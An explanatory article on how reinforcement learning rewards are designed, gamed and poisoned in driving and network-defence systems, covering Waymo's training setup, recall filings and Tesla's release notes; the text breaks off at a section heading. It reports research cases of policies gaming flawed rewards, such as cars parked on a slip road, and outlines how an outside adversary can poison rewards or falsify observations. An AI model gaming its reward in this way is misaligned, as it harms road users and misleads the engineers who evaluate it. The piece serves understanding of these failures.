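# Reinforcement learning in deployed driving and cyber defence systems, and how its reward functions fail or are manipulated

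## How reinforcement learning uses a reward, and how a reward can fail

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. Engineers supply the scoring rule and somewhere to practise, usually a simulator, but not the correct actions. The method suits driving because a drive consists of thousands of small decisions whose effects often appear only later. It suits the defence of computer networks for the same reason, since a defender has to keep choosing which machines to inspect, cut off or restore while an intruder moves around.

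The scoring rule is also the weak point, because the program gets better at whatever the rule scores, and the rule only approximates what passengers, pedestrians or network users want. Outsiders have trouble judging how good the approximation is in deployed vehicles and security systems, because companies seldom publish these rules and most of the failures that researchers have documented happened in simulators. Clear terms therefore matter, especially for separating a bad rule from a program that exploits it and from an attacker who interferes with it.

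### States, actions, rewards and returns

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example small enough to work out by hand, adapted here from a bicycle to a car. A road has four junctions, A, B, C and D, and a destination just past D. At each junction the car can drive on or turn back. It loses one point for each stretch between junctions, to account for the time it takes, and earns 100 points for the last stretch, from D to the destination.

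The state is the situation the car is in, which on this road means only the junction it has reached. The action is what the car does there. In the highway simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the state contains the position and speed of a car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and the action is how hard to accelerate. A policy is the learned rule that turns states into actions. It need not pick one fixed action per state. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a map from each state to probabilities over actions.

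The reward is the number that follows each move, and the reward function is the formula or model that produces it. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run. A car that drives straight from A to the destination receives rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 100, for a return of 97. If it doubles back once on the way, it drives two extra stretches at −1 each, and its return is 95.

Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the direct trip has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9, or about 70.2, and the trip with one detour has a return of about 55.0. Discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the return finite in tasks that have no natural end. In Knox and colleagues' rough description, training alternates between estimating how much return the present policy earns and changing the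 policy so that it earns more. Many algorithms use a separate neural network, called the value network, to make this estimate.

Writing a reward function for driving is hard. Knox and colleagues say a full account of a good drive would have to measure progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must then combine all of these into one number. The true objective is what the designers and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The program trains on a proxy reward, which is a measurable substitute for that objective.

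Imitation learning does not use a reward function. The program learns from recordings of human driving to reproduce the action the human took in each state. On the four-junction road, it would copy a driver who always turned back at C as faithfully as drivers who went straight to the destination. Its typical problem is drift, in which a small copying error puts the car somewhere no recorded driver went, the recordings don't show what to do there, and more errors follow. Reinforcement learning lets the program practise recovering from its own mistakes, but it requires a sensible score for every situation the program might reach.

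### Why driving in circles can pay

A sparse reward scores only a few events, such as arrival. Sparse rewards are often closest to what the designer wants, but they are hard to learn from. A program that begins by acting more or less at random may never reach the destination of a real trip, and so never learns that arriving is rewarded. A dense reward scores many events, at nearly every step, which gives the program feedback to learn from. Designers often turn a sparse reward into a dense one by reward shaping, which means adding reward for behaviour that they think leads to good outcomes.

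The obvious extra reward for driving is a bonus for progress. Klassen adds 3 points for every stretch driven in the right direction and keeps the 1-point penalty for each stretch. Driving forward from A to B now earns 2 points and driving back loses 1, so the car returns to where it started with a net gain of 1 point, and it can repeat the trip.

The remedy is to pay for being somewhere better and charge the same amount for giving that up. The designer attaches a number Φ (phi), the potential, to each state as a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds to each move from state s to state s′ the shaping reward

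F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen sets Φ to 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C, and 9 at both D and the destination, with no discounting. Going from A to B still earns a bonus of 3, but going back now brings a penalty of 3 in addition to the penalty for time. The returns for a trip that starts at A are as follows.

| Trip from A | True return | With +3 for each forward stretch | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
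| Straight to the destination | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour back and forth | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The simple bonus gives the worst trip the highest score and lets a car that never arrives increase its return without limit. The potential-based version adds the same 9 points to every completed trip, so the trips are still ranked correctly.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes this problem in a program that had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm explain that they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

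Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best. This is because each state's potential is added when the car arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the potentials of the states in between cancel. Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If γ is 0.9 and the potentials of A and B are 0 and 3, moving from A to B brings 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Moving back brings 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, which counts as −2.7 because it comes one step later, so the shaping rewards for the loop add up to zero.

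Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves on a loop can still bring positive shaping reward, and that the cancellation only prevents a policy from raising its total by looping. In a given state, shaping lowers the best return obtainable after each action by the same Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward of another form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something further about the task.

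Even a badly chosen potential Φ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, though a good one helps the program learn faster. The ideal potential for each state would be the best return obtainable from it, but that is what the program is trying to learn, so designers use estimates such as the distance left to travel. However, if a drive can end either at the destination or in a crash, and the two end states have different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) favours one ending over the other and can change the ranking. The standard fix is to set Φ to zero at every ending.

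Even then, the guarantee covers the best policy and says little about how a program learns it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid with a goal and patches of lava that end the run, where Φ is based on straight-line distance to the goal. At half the starting distance, the best step forward brings a shaping reward of at most 0.12. Stepping into the lava brings 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero, as the condition on endings requires. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the run ends in the lava or at the goal, so only the task's own reward differs between the two. But a program that has not yet learned to look far ahead gets a large immediate bonus for stepping into the lava. In a driving system, a collision could play the same role.

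In practice, designers often use rewards without this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct bonuses that lack it. Knox and colleagues judged that most of the published driving rewards they reviewed contained some kind of shaping.

### Misspecification, gaming and tampering

The circling bicycle involves two things that people often confuse, a faulty reward formula and a policy that exploits the fault. The fault is called reward misspecification, and it means that the reward function ranks some behaviour differently from the true objective. A reward function can be misspecified even if nobody has trained anything on it. Knox and colleagues give a driving example, a published reward function that subtracts points for changing lanes. Staying in lane usually goes with good driving, but the formula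 alone shows that the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

In moving target defence, a defender keeps changing a network's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes learning such a defence by weighing the uncertainty it creates for attackers against the usability lost with each change. If a designer left out the loss of usability, the reward function would give a higher reward to a network that changes every minute, and on which no one can work, than to a stable and reasonably safe one.

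On a strict reading, reward misspecification is nearly universal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. They prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. They acknowledge that this standard is very demanding, since a single misranked pair is enough to fail it and training may never produce policies close to that pair. The result is better read as a reason to examine what policies trained on a driving reward actually do, rather than whether the reward is perfect.

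A policy games its reward when it earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. This is also called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". A misspecified reward does not always lead to gaming. In Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, larger policy networks gamed a misspecified reward that smaller ones did not. Cars on a slip road have to merge into traffic, and the true objective includes a short average commute. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which sounds equivalent. Small networks trained on this proxy learned to merge, slowing the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road and kept them there, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down.

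The four-junction road gives the same result in arithmetic. With the simple bonus of 3 and γ at 0.9, shuttling between A and B forever is worth 5.8 and driving to the destination is worth 78.3, so a policy that maximises this reward goes straight there despite the faulty bonus. With γ at 0.999, the endless shuttle is worth about 501 and the drive 106, so whether the fault shows depends on a setting that looks like a technical detail of the learning method.

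On the network with no charge for disruption, gaming would be a policy that learns to reconfigure everything at every step. (That example is hypothetical, like the reward function behind it.)

There is some disagreement about where gaming begins, because "behaviour its designers did not want" is open to interpretation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a firmer definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than some baseline policy. For driving, the baseline can be ordinary human driving, which makes the test usable if somebody can measure the true reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from flawed training environments, where the scoring may be reasonable but a glitch lets the program skip the task. Pan and colleagues found such a glitch in a video game, where some policies exploited a bug that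 froze their plane at the start of a level, so that it survived without flying. The remedy in that case is to fix the simulator rather than the reward formula.

In reward tampering by an adversary, also called reward poisoning, an outsider changes the rewards that reach the program, though the formula may be sound and the program may learn exactly as it should. (Skalse and colleagues use "reward tampering" to mean a program corrupting the source of its own reward. Here it always means tampering by an outsider.) *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) sets out the usual threat model. The adversary wants the program to learn a target policy, sees each state, action and reward during training, and passes on an altered reward. The paper measures the size of an attack as the sum of all the differences between true and altered rewards. Its practical example is training in a simulator that the developer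 has no good reason to trust.

A carmaker might train a car on the four-junction road in such a simulator, with no shaping and γ at 0.9. The adversary changes one number, so that the simulator reports a reward of −20 instead of 100 when the car reaches its destination. Driving there is now worth about −17.3, while shuttling back and forth forever is worth −10, so the best policy by the reported rewards never arrives. The adversary alters the reward by 120 at each arrival, and the total alteration stops growing as the car learns not to arrive. On a network, an intruder who can write to the training server might add reward whenever the defence agent leaves a certain machine unwatched, then attack through that machine after the agent is released.

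Huang and colleagues point out that attackers can alter the observations a learning program receives and the commands it sends, as well as its rewards. Changing the observations, called state manipulation, can also change the reward, because software often computes the reward from the same readings. For example, an attacker who deletes alerts from a log also removes the penalties those alerts would have triggered.

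### Where a policy has run, and whether it is still learning

The importance of a documented failure depends on how far the system had been deployed. A policy that parks cars on a slip road in a simulator, for example, has harmed no one. The cases can be sorted into four levels of deployment. The lowest is simulator only, meaning that the policy has acted only in a software model of a road or a network. In network defence, such a model is often called a cyber gym, and the agent faces scripted or learned attackers. Some driving simulators only replay recorded traffic, while in a closed-loop simulation the policy's actions change what happens next, so the car behind brakes when the car it controls cuts in.

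The next level, test network or emulation, applies mainly to security. The policy acts on real operating systems and tools, on isolated or virtual machines that nobody needs for their work. In a field test, it acts on public roads or a working network for a limited time while experimenters watch. In production, customers or the public rely on it in ordinary use. The level describes where the finished policy has acted, even if it learned somewhere else. For example, a policy can learn entirely in a simulator and then drive real cars. The circling bicycle and the highway merge are both simulator only.

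A second question is whether the system stops learning before release. Huang and colleagues divide the work into a training phase, in which the program improves its policy by interacting with a simulator or the real environment, a testing phase, and an execution phase, in which the policy is put into use. If the developers freeze the policy after training, it becomes a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without needing a reward. A car or cyber defence agent with a frozen policy therefore normally computes no reward once deployed.

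A frozen policy has no reward signal after release, so an adversary who wants to tamper with the reward has to do it during training, through access to the simulator, the logged data or the servers. State manipulation is still possible after release, because false sensor readings can lead the policy to a bad action, but they cannot change the policy itself. Freezing does not protect against misspecification or gaming. If the policy learned in the simulator that stopping on the slip road earns reward, it will stop on real slip roads too until someone replaces it.

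A policy that keeps learning in use is riskier than one fixed before deployment because it still needs rewards, which attackers can try to manipulate for as long as the system runs. It can also find new ways to game its reward after testing has ended. The case for accepting these risks is stronger in network defence than in driving. Huang and colleagues argue that precise models of computer networks are often unavailable and that defenders do not know in advance how attackers will behave, so a defence has to adapt while it is running.

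Some systems are not clearly either frozen or learning. For example, some driving software plans as it drives, scoring several candidate manoeuvres and choosing the best. Knox and colleagues note that the cost function it uses is a reward function with the sign reversed. Such a car therefore computes something like a reward on the road, even if it learns nothing from it. A manufacturer may also freeze each version of a policy, collect recordings from the cars that run it, and train the next version on them. An attacker who can corrupt those recordings can then influence the next version's training, even though every car on the road has a frozen policy.

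## Waymo: training a robotaxi driver against an automated critic

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides in driverless cars. The company says it uses reinforcement learning to train the software that drives them. By August 2026 the cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Two recalls described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) appear to have covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

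Most public knowledge of the training comes from two Waymo posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Both are partly advocacy. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that the company published the August post to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving.

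### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo divides its system into a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic. The Driver is the policy, which turns sensor readings into a planned path for the car. It practises in the Simulator, and the Critic is an automated evaluator that judges how well it drives. (Researchers also use the word "critic" for the value network inside many learning algorithms, which is a different thing.)

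Engineers adapt all three from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. One component combines camera, lidar and radar readings into a picture of the objects around the car. A slower component, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be clear but the car should still turn around or take another route. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories.

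Waymo uses reinforcement learning in what it calls the inner loop, where the Driver receives rewards and penalties in the Simulator. The simulation is closed-loop because Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company announced a model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that creates virtual worlds for further practice in rare situations.

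In the outer loop, the Critic searches the fleet's logs from real roads and flags poor driving. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event and uses it as training data. The Simulator then tests the retrained Driver, and the Critic checks that the fault is gone. Waymo releases the new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Neither post describes a car that learns while it drives, so the outer loop appears to match the arrangement described earlier, in which recordings from one frozen version help train the next. Waymo doesn't explain whether the Driver is trained only to imitate the improved behaviour or also by reinforcement learning on those events.

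The models from this first stage are too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". The Critic and the Simulator have students too, because running the teachers over hundreds of millions of miles would take too much computing power. Waymo does not say whether it applies reinforcement learning to the teacher, the student or both, so the Driver network in the car may never have been trained directly on a reward. Even then, it could copy bad behaviour that a faulty reward had taught its teacher.

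A separate onboard validation layer checks every trajectory the student Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates.

This layer's independence depends on how Waymo built it. Gravell, an outside reader, presumed in *Waymo AI*, based on the December post, that it was not trained. In August, however, Waymo called it "AI-based" and said that it incorporates techniques like reinforcement learning. The limits may still be fixed rules that learned components help to apply. Any part that Waymo trained by reinforcement learning had its own reward function, which the company has not published either.

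### What Waymo discloses about the Critic

Waymo says the Critic is tuned to catch problems such as unsafe driving, traffic violations, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It reviews the millions of miles the fleet drives each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation, and leaves the most complex cases to human engineers.

Waymo says that the Simulator and the Critic power the inner loop, which leaves room for terms in the reward other than the Critic's score. Gravell interprets that score as the reward. Waymo also says that the foundation model's explicit list of objects and road features provides "strong verifiable feedback signals" for the Critic and for reinforcement learning. This suggests that software computes part of the reward from facts it can check, such as whether the car's outline touched another object, and that a learned model scores the rest.

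Neither post gives a formula or weights, so an outsider can't work out how much extra collision risk the training would trade for a smoother ride, or whether the Driver is penalised more for stopping at an ambiguous row of cones than for driving past it. Waymo also doesn't report how often the Critic passes bad driving or flags good driving, and it gives no example of a Driver that learned to exploit the Critic. Policies exploit flaws in their rewards often enough in research simulators that a programme of this size has probably run into some cases.

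Interesting Engineering's repost of a Waymo job advertisement, *Principal Software Engineer Driver Understanding Evaluation*, lists "evaluation metrics and reward functions" as part of the work. Another Waymo advertisement, for a job assessing the fleet's driving, mentions reward functions and reinforcement learning from human preferences, a method in which people compare examples and a model learns to score them as people would. This is thin evidence, since an advertisement describes a job and not a finished system. But if the same people write both the rewards and the tests, something they overlook in one could easily be missing from the other.

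### The reward in Waymo's 2022 paper

The most detailed reward that Waymo has published is in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Waymo, Google and the University of California, Berkeley. They trained a driving policy on a mixture of imitation and reward. The policy drove only in a simulator, and Waymo has not said whether its production system uses any of this reward.

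Lu and colleagues started from the difficulty that Knox and colleagues had described, that nobody knows how to write down good driving as a formula. They avoided most of it by letting the policy learn ordinary driving from human recordings, so that the reward only had to cover safety. It has two terms, which they add together at every step:

R_collision = min(d_vehicle − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − d_edge, limited to the range from −2 to 0

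Here d_vehicle is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the edge of the road, negative while the car is on the road and positive once it has left. The 1 in each formula is a one-metre offset, so the penalty begins before the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road. A few worked examples show how the formulas behave.

| Situation at one step | Collision term | Off-road term | Reward |
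|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m from the nearest vehicle, 2 m inside the road edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passing a parked car at 0.6 m, 2 m inside the edge | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Touching another vehicle, 2 m inside the edge | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 m from the nearest vehicle, 0.5 m inside the edge | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 m from the nearest vehicle, 1 m or more off the road | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The offsets are a form of reward shaping. Lu and colleagues compared their reward with a sparse one that gave −1 for a collision or for leaving the road and 0 otherwise, and the dense version led to fewer such events. The shaping is not potential-based, so it may change which policy is best. For example, a careful driver on a narrow street may have to pass parked cars at a distance of 60 centimetres, and this reward penalises every step spent that close. The formula also ignores speed, so at any one step a gentle scrape receives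 the same penalty as a violent crash.

The paper describes the collision term as measuring distance only to other vehicles. But it counts hitting any object as a failure, and in one example the trained policy leaves room for a pedestrian, so the description may just be imprecise.

To combine the reward with imitation, Lu and colleagues trained the policy to maximise

expected return + λ × average of log π(a|s) over the recordings,

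where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action a that the human driver took in state s, and λ (lambda) sets how much imitation counts. In familiar situations both parts guide the policy. In situations that the recordings don't cover, imitation has little to offer and the policy relies mainly on the reward. In practice the program alternated between the two, with one imitation update for every eight reinforcement learning updates.

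The recordings came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of which were used for training. Most segments are uneventful, so Lu and colleagues used a separate model to predict how likely each one was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again in simulation. That model had been trained on about 86,000 examples labelled by people. The researchers could then train and test on the hardest 1 percent or 10 percent of segments.

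The researchers compared the mixture with plain imitation, with a stronger kind of imitation called MGAIL, and with training on reward alone. In MGAIL, the policy trains in the simulator and learns to drive in a way that resembles the human recordings as a whole. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest 10 percent. A failure is a ten-second segment in which the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the policy covered along the route as a share of the human driver's distance.

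| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the mixture failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL and 40 percent less often than training on reward alone, and the paper highlights these improvements. On the full test set, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the mixture, although the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. So there is good evidence that adding a reward helps in dangerous situations, but only weak evidence that it helps in ordinary driving, where there are plenty of human examples to copy.

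### What that reward left out

Neither term can rise above zero, so a car that keeps a metre away from other vehicles and from the edge of the road earns the highest possible reward whether it is moving or standing still. The formula does not reward progress, and the policies trained with it covered less of the route. The mixture drove 88 percent of the human distance and the reward-only policy 71 percent. The reward-only policy might have driven even less if stopping had been safe in that simulator, where the cars behind followed their recorded paths and did not brake.

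Lu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for progress. A small reward significantly increased progress without a major loss of safety, while a large one made performance worse. They had to find the right amount by experiment because the formula does not specify how many metres of progress are worth a given risk of collision.

The reward also omits traffic rules, so the policy could learn them only by imitation. Lu and colleagues attribute a small number of the mixture's failures to this omission. They sorted a sample of 40 failures from the mixture and 40 from MGAIL by type, so the counts show how the policies failed, not how often. The red-light figures only weakly support their explanation, since one of the mixture's failures was a red-light violation that ended in a collision, compared with two of MGAIL's. The difference was larger for lane changes. Seven of the mixture's failures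 involved moving into another lane and causing a collision, while none of MGAIL's did. A reward based on distance from vehicles and road edges, but not on lane markings, could well encourage such moves, although the paper does not test this explanation.

The largest group of failures in the mixture's sample, 15 against 6 for MGAIL, is collisions in which another road user hit the car after it did something different from the human driver. Some of these may be products of the simulator. If the policy slows down where the human kept going, a replayed car hits it from behind, while a real driver would often brake. But slowing down for no visible reason is dangerous on real roads too, so these failures shouldn't all be dismissed. The paper recommends reactive traffic as future work, and the closed-loop traffic in Waymo's current Simulator addresses the problem of replayed cars that don't react.

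The reward-only policy drove less comfortably, swerving more than human drivers and accelerating abruptly. The discount factor of 0.92 may also have led the policies to underweight future penalties. If they acted 15 times a second, the sampling rate of the recordings, a penalty two seconds away counted only about 8 percent as much as an immediate one.

Lu and colleagues proposed adding progress, traffic rules and passenger comfort to the reward. The Critic now evaluates much the same things. A formula can measure the distance to the next car, but writing one that measures whether a driver handled a blocked junction sensibly is much harder, so developers increasingly use learned evaluators for such judgements.

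### When a learned evaluator is wrong

Academic papers describe such evaluators in more detail than Waymo does. *DriveCritic* (2025) argues that a leading rule-based driving score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, does not account for context. The researchers collected difficult scenes in which context decides which of two trajectories is better, asked people to choose the better one, and trained a vision-language model to make the same choices. *DriveReward* (2026), by another team, used a model of this type as the reward itself, training three driving policies to raise the driving score it predicted. When the researchers added the model's scores for following and for legality to the reward, safety improved across the policies and driving efficiency fell slightly. Both projects used only recorded driving and simulators.

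A learned evaluator can recognise things that no formula covers, but it makes mistakes, and training against it tends to steer the policy towards those mistakes. Suppose a car can choose among ten manoeuvres that all deserve a score of 5, and the evaluator scores nine correctly but gives the tenth an 8. The average error across all ten is only 0.3, which would look good in a test. But a policy trained to maximise the score will choose the tenth every time, so the error on its actual driving is 3. In a simulator that runs billions of miles, the policy has many opportunities to find even a rare mistake.

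Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and in some ways it is, because an improvement in recognising cyclists can benefit all three. But they can also share errors. If the foundation model tends to misread a certain arrangement of traffic cones, the Driver may enter the closed lane and the Critic may not detect the mistake. The reward would then reinforce the Driver's behaviour, and the outer loop might never flag the event.

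Waymo acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". To address this, it combines the Critic with what it calls calibrated driving data, so that it can measure driving quality precisely in any scenario. Waymo says it also bases software release decisions on several complementary evaluation methods and expert human judgement, and that feedback from riders and communities helps it identify faults.

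How well this works depends on how much of the checking is independent of the foundation model. Collisions, traffic citations and passenger complaints are independent because they reach Waymo whether or not the Critic flags a problem. Human reviewers are independent only to the extent that they review driving the Critic did not select. Waymo does not explain how it calibrates the data or how often people overrule the Critic. The validation layer can stop a bad plan on the road, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours such plans, and it can't catch a bad plan if it misreads the scene in the same way as the Driver.

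### What the recall documents attribute to training

If a faulty reward had caused dangerous driving on public roads, recall documents might show it. In the United States, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Three of Waymo's filings, dated from December 2025 to July 2026, describe driving errors in some detail. None attributes an error to a reward or a training objective, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three.

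The December 2025 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and concerns their behaviour around stopped school buses. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over remaining stopped for a school bus.

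This behaviour could come from a reward function that penalised blocking a bus more than moving off too early, or from priority rules that engineers had written by hand. The filing does establish that the cars tended to make way before the fault arose, and that this did no harm of this kind until the predictions changed. If a car's predictions wrongly indicate that it is blocking a bus, it can act badly even if its priorities are reasonable.

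NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) comes closest to describing a faulty objective. It covers 3,871 vehicles, some of which drove at speed into motorway construction zones. On 18 May 2026 alone, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Such wrong priorities could come from the weights in a reward, a planner's cost function or a fixed rule, and the filing does not specify which.

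The flooded-road incident that led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is similar. An empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Perception worked at least in part, so the fault probably lay in the decision to continue. Waymo's interim remedy kept the cars away from places and weather where they might meet such a flood, but it did not explain why the car made that decision.

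Waymo had updated all its driverless cars with the changed priorities by the end of June 2026, but according to Rivers it recorded eight more incidents in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways throughout the country. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reported that the company was still working on a remedy in late November. The second November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Neither report mentions training as a cause.

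Two open investigations might reveal more. In January 2026 NHTSA opened one into a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), gives no cause. In November the agency began to examine whether the school bus remedy had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency intends to determine what caused the later incidents, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Investigators would need the reward function and the training records, as well as the cars' logs, to trace those incidents to a reward.

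## Tesla, Wayve and other makers: what is disclosed about rewards in production cars

Tesla supplies software trained partly by reinforcement learning to far more cars than Waymo operates, but it has disclosed less about the rewards. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on most roads, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a June conference talk, that 1.3 million cars have Tesla's driving software. Most of what outsiders know about the rewards comes from a few lines in Tesla's release notes and remarks in Elluswamy's talks.

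### What Tesla's release notes establish

Three items in Tesla's release notes for FSD version 14.3, from April 2026, concern reinforcement learning. Tesla says it upgraded the reinforcement learning stage of training, which improved driving in a wide variety of situations. It says it also improved the handling of small animals by training on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety", and the handling of complicated traffic lights by training on hard examples from its customers' cars. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* copied the notes from Sawyer Merritt, a prominent Tesla influencer.

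So Tesla uses reinforcement learning on the network it sells, and did so before April, since it already had something to upgrade. It also adjusts the rewards to correct particular weaknesses. The word "stage" implies that there are other training stages. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes the core of the system as a network that learns to imitate good human driving. Imitation probably comes first and reinforcement learning afterwards, though Tesla has not disclosed the sequence.

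The notes contain no formula or weights, and no figures for animals hit or lights misjudged. Tesla changed both the examples and the rewards for small animals, so even if the cars now handle animals better, an outsider can't tell how much the new rewards contributed.

Tesla doesn't define "proactive safety" either. In his talks, Elluswamy uses the phrase to mean reacting to trouble before it reaches the car's path. He shows a Tesla that starts to brake when the car ahead begins to skid, before that car has hit the barrier. It is hard to decide how large a reward for this kind of caution should be. Suppose an animal at the roadside runs out once in every 50 passes, the penalty for hitting it is 20 points, and slowing down prevents the collision but loses 1 point for the delay. Keeping up speed loses 0.4 points on average, so the car would not slow down. With a bonus of 2 points for slowing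 early, the car would slow for every animal, which means slowing 50 times, on average, to prevent one collision.

Many people would want that on an empty street, but fewer would with a lorry close behind. If the car earned the bonus every time it slowed, it could also speed up and slow down again beside the same animal to collect it again, as the bicycle did when it circled for its progress reward. Tesla may have avoided both problems. It knows that needless braking is a fault, because it lists "fewer false slowdowns" as an improvement in its July notes for older cars.

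The notes for version 14.3.7, in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), repeat the three items almost word for word, so their reappearance in August isn't evidence of a further upgrade. The list for version 15, published in November in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), has no item on reinforcement learning or rewards. Tesla may still use both, since release notes are meant to tell customers about changes, not to document how the company trains its network.

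Tesla says in the August notes that it unified the model behind FSD, its Robotaxi service and Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a parked car. Some Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so a fault the shared model learned from a reward could appear with no driver to correct it.

The rewards used to train newer Teslas also affect older ones indirectly. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.20.5.1* (2026), Tesla distilled the newer cars' model into a version for its older computer, which passed on the improvements from reinforcement learning. Faults could be passed on in the same way, as with Waymo's student networks.

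### Collisions in a generated world

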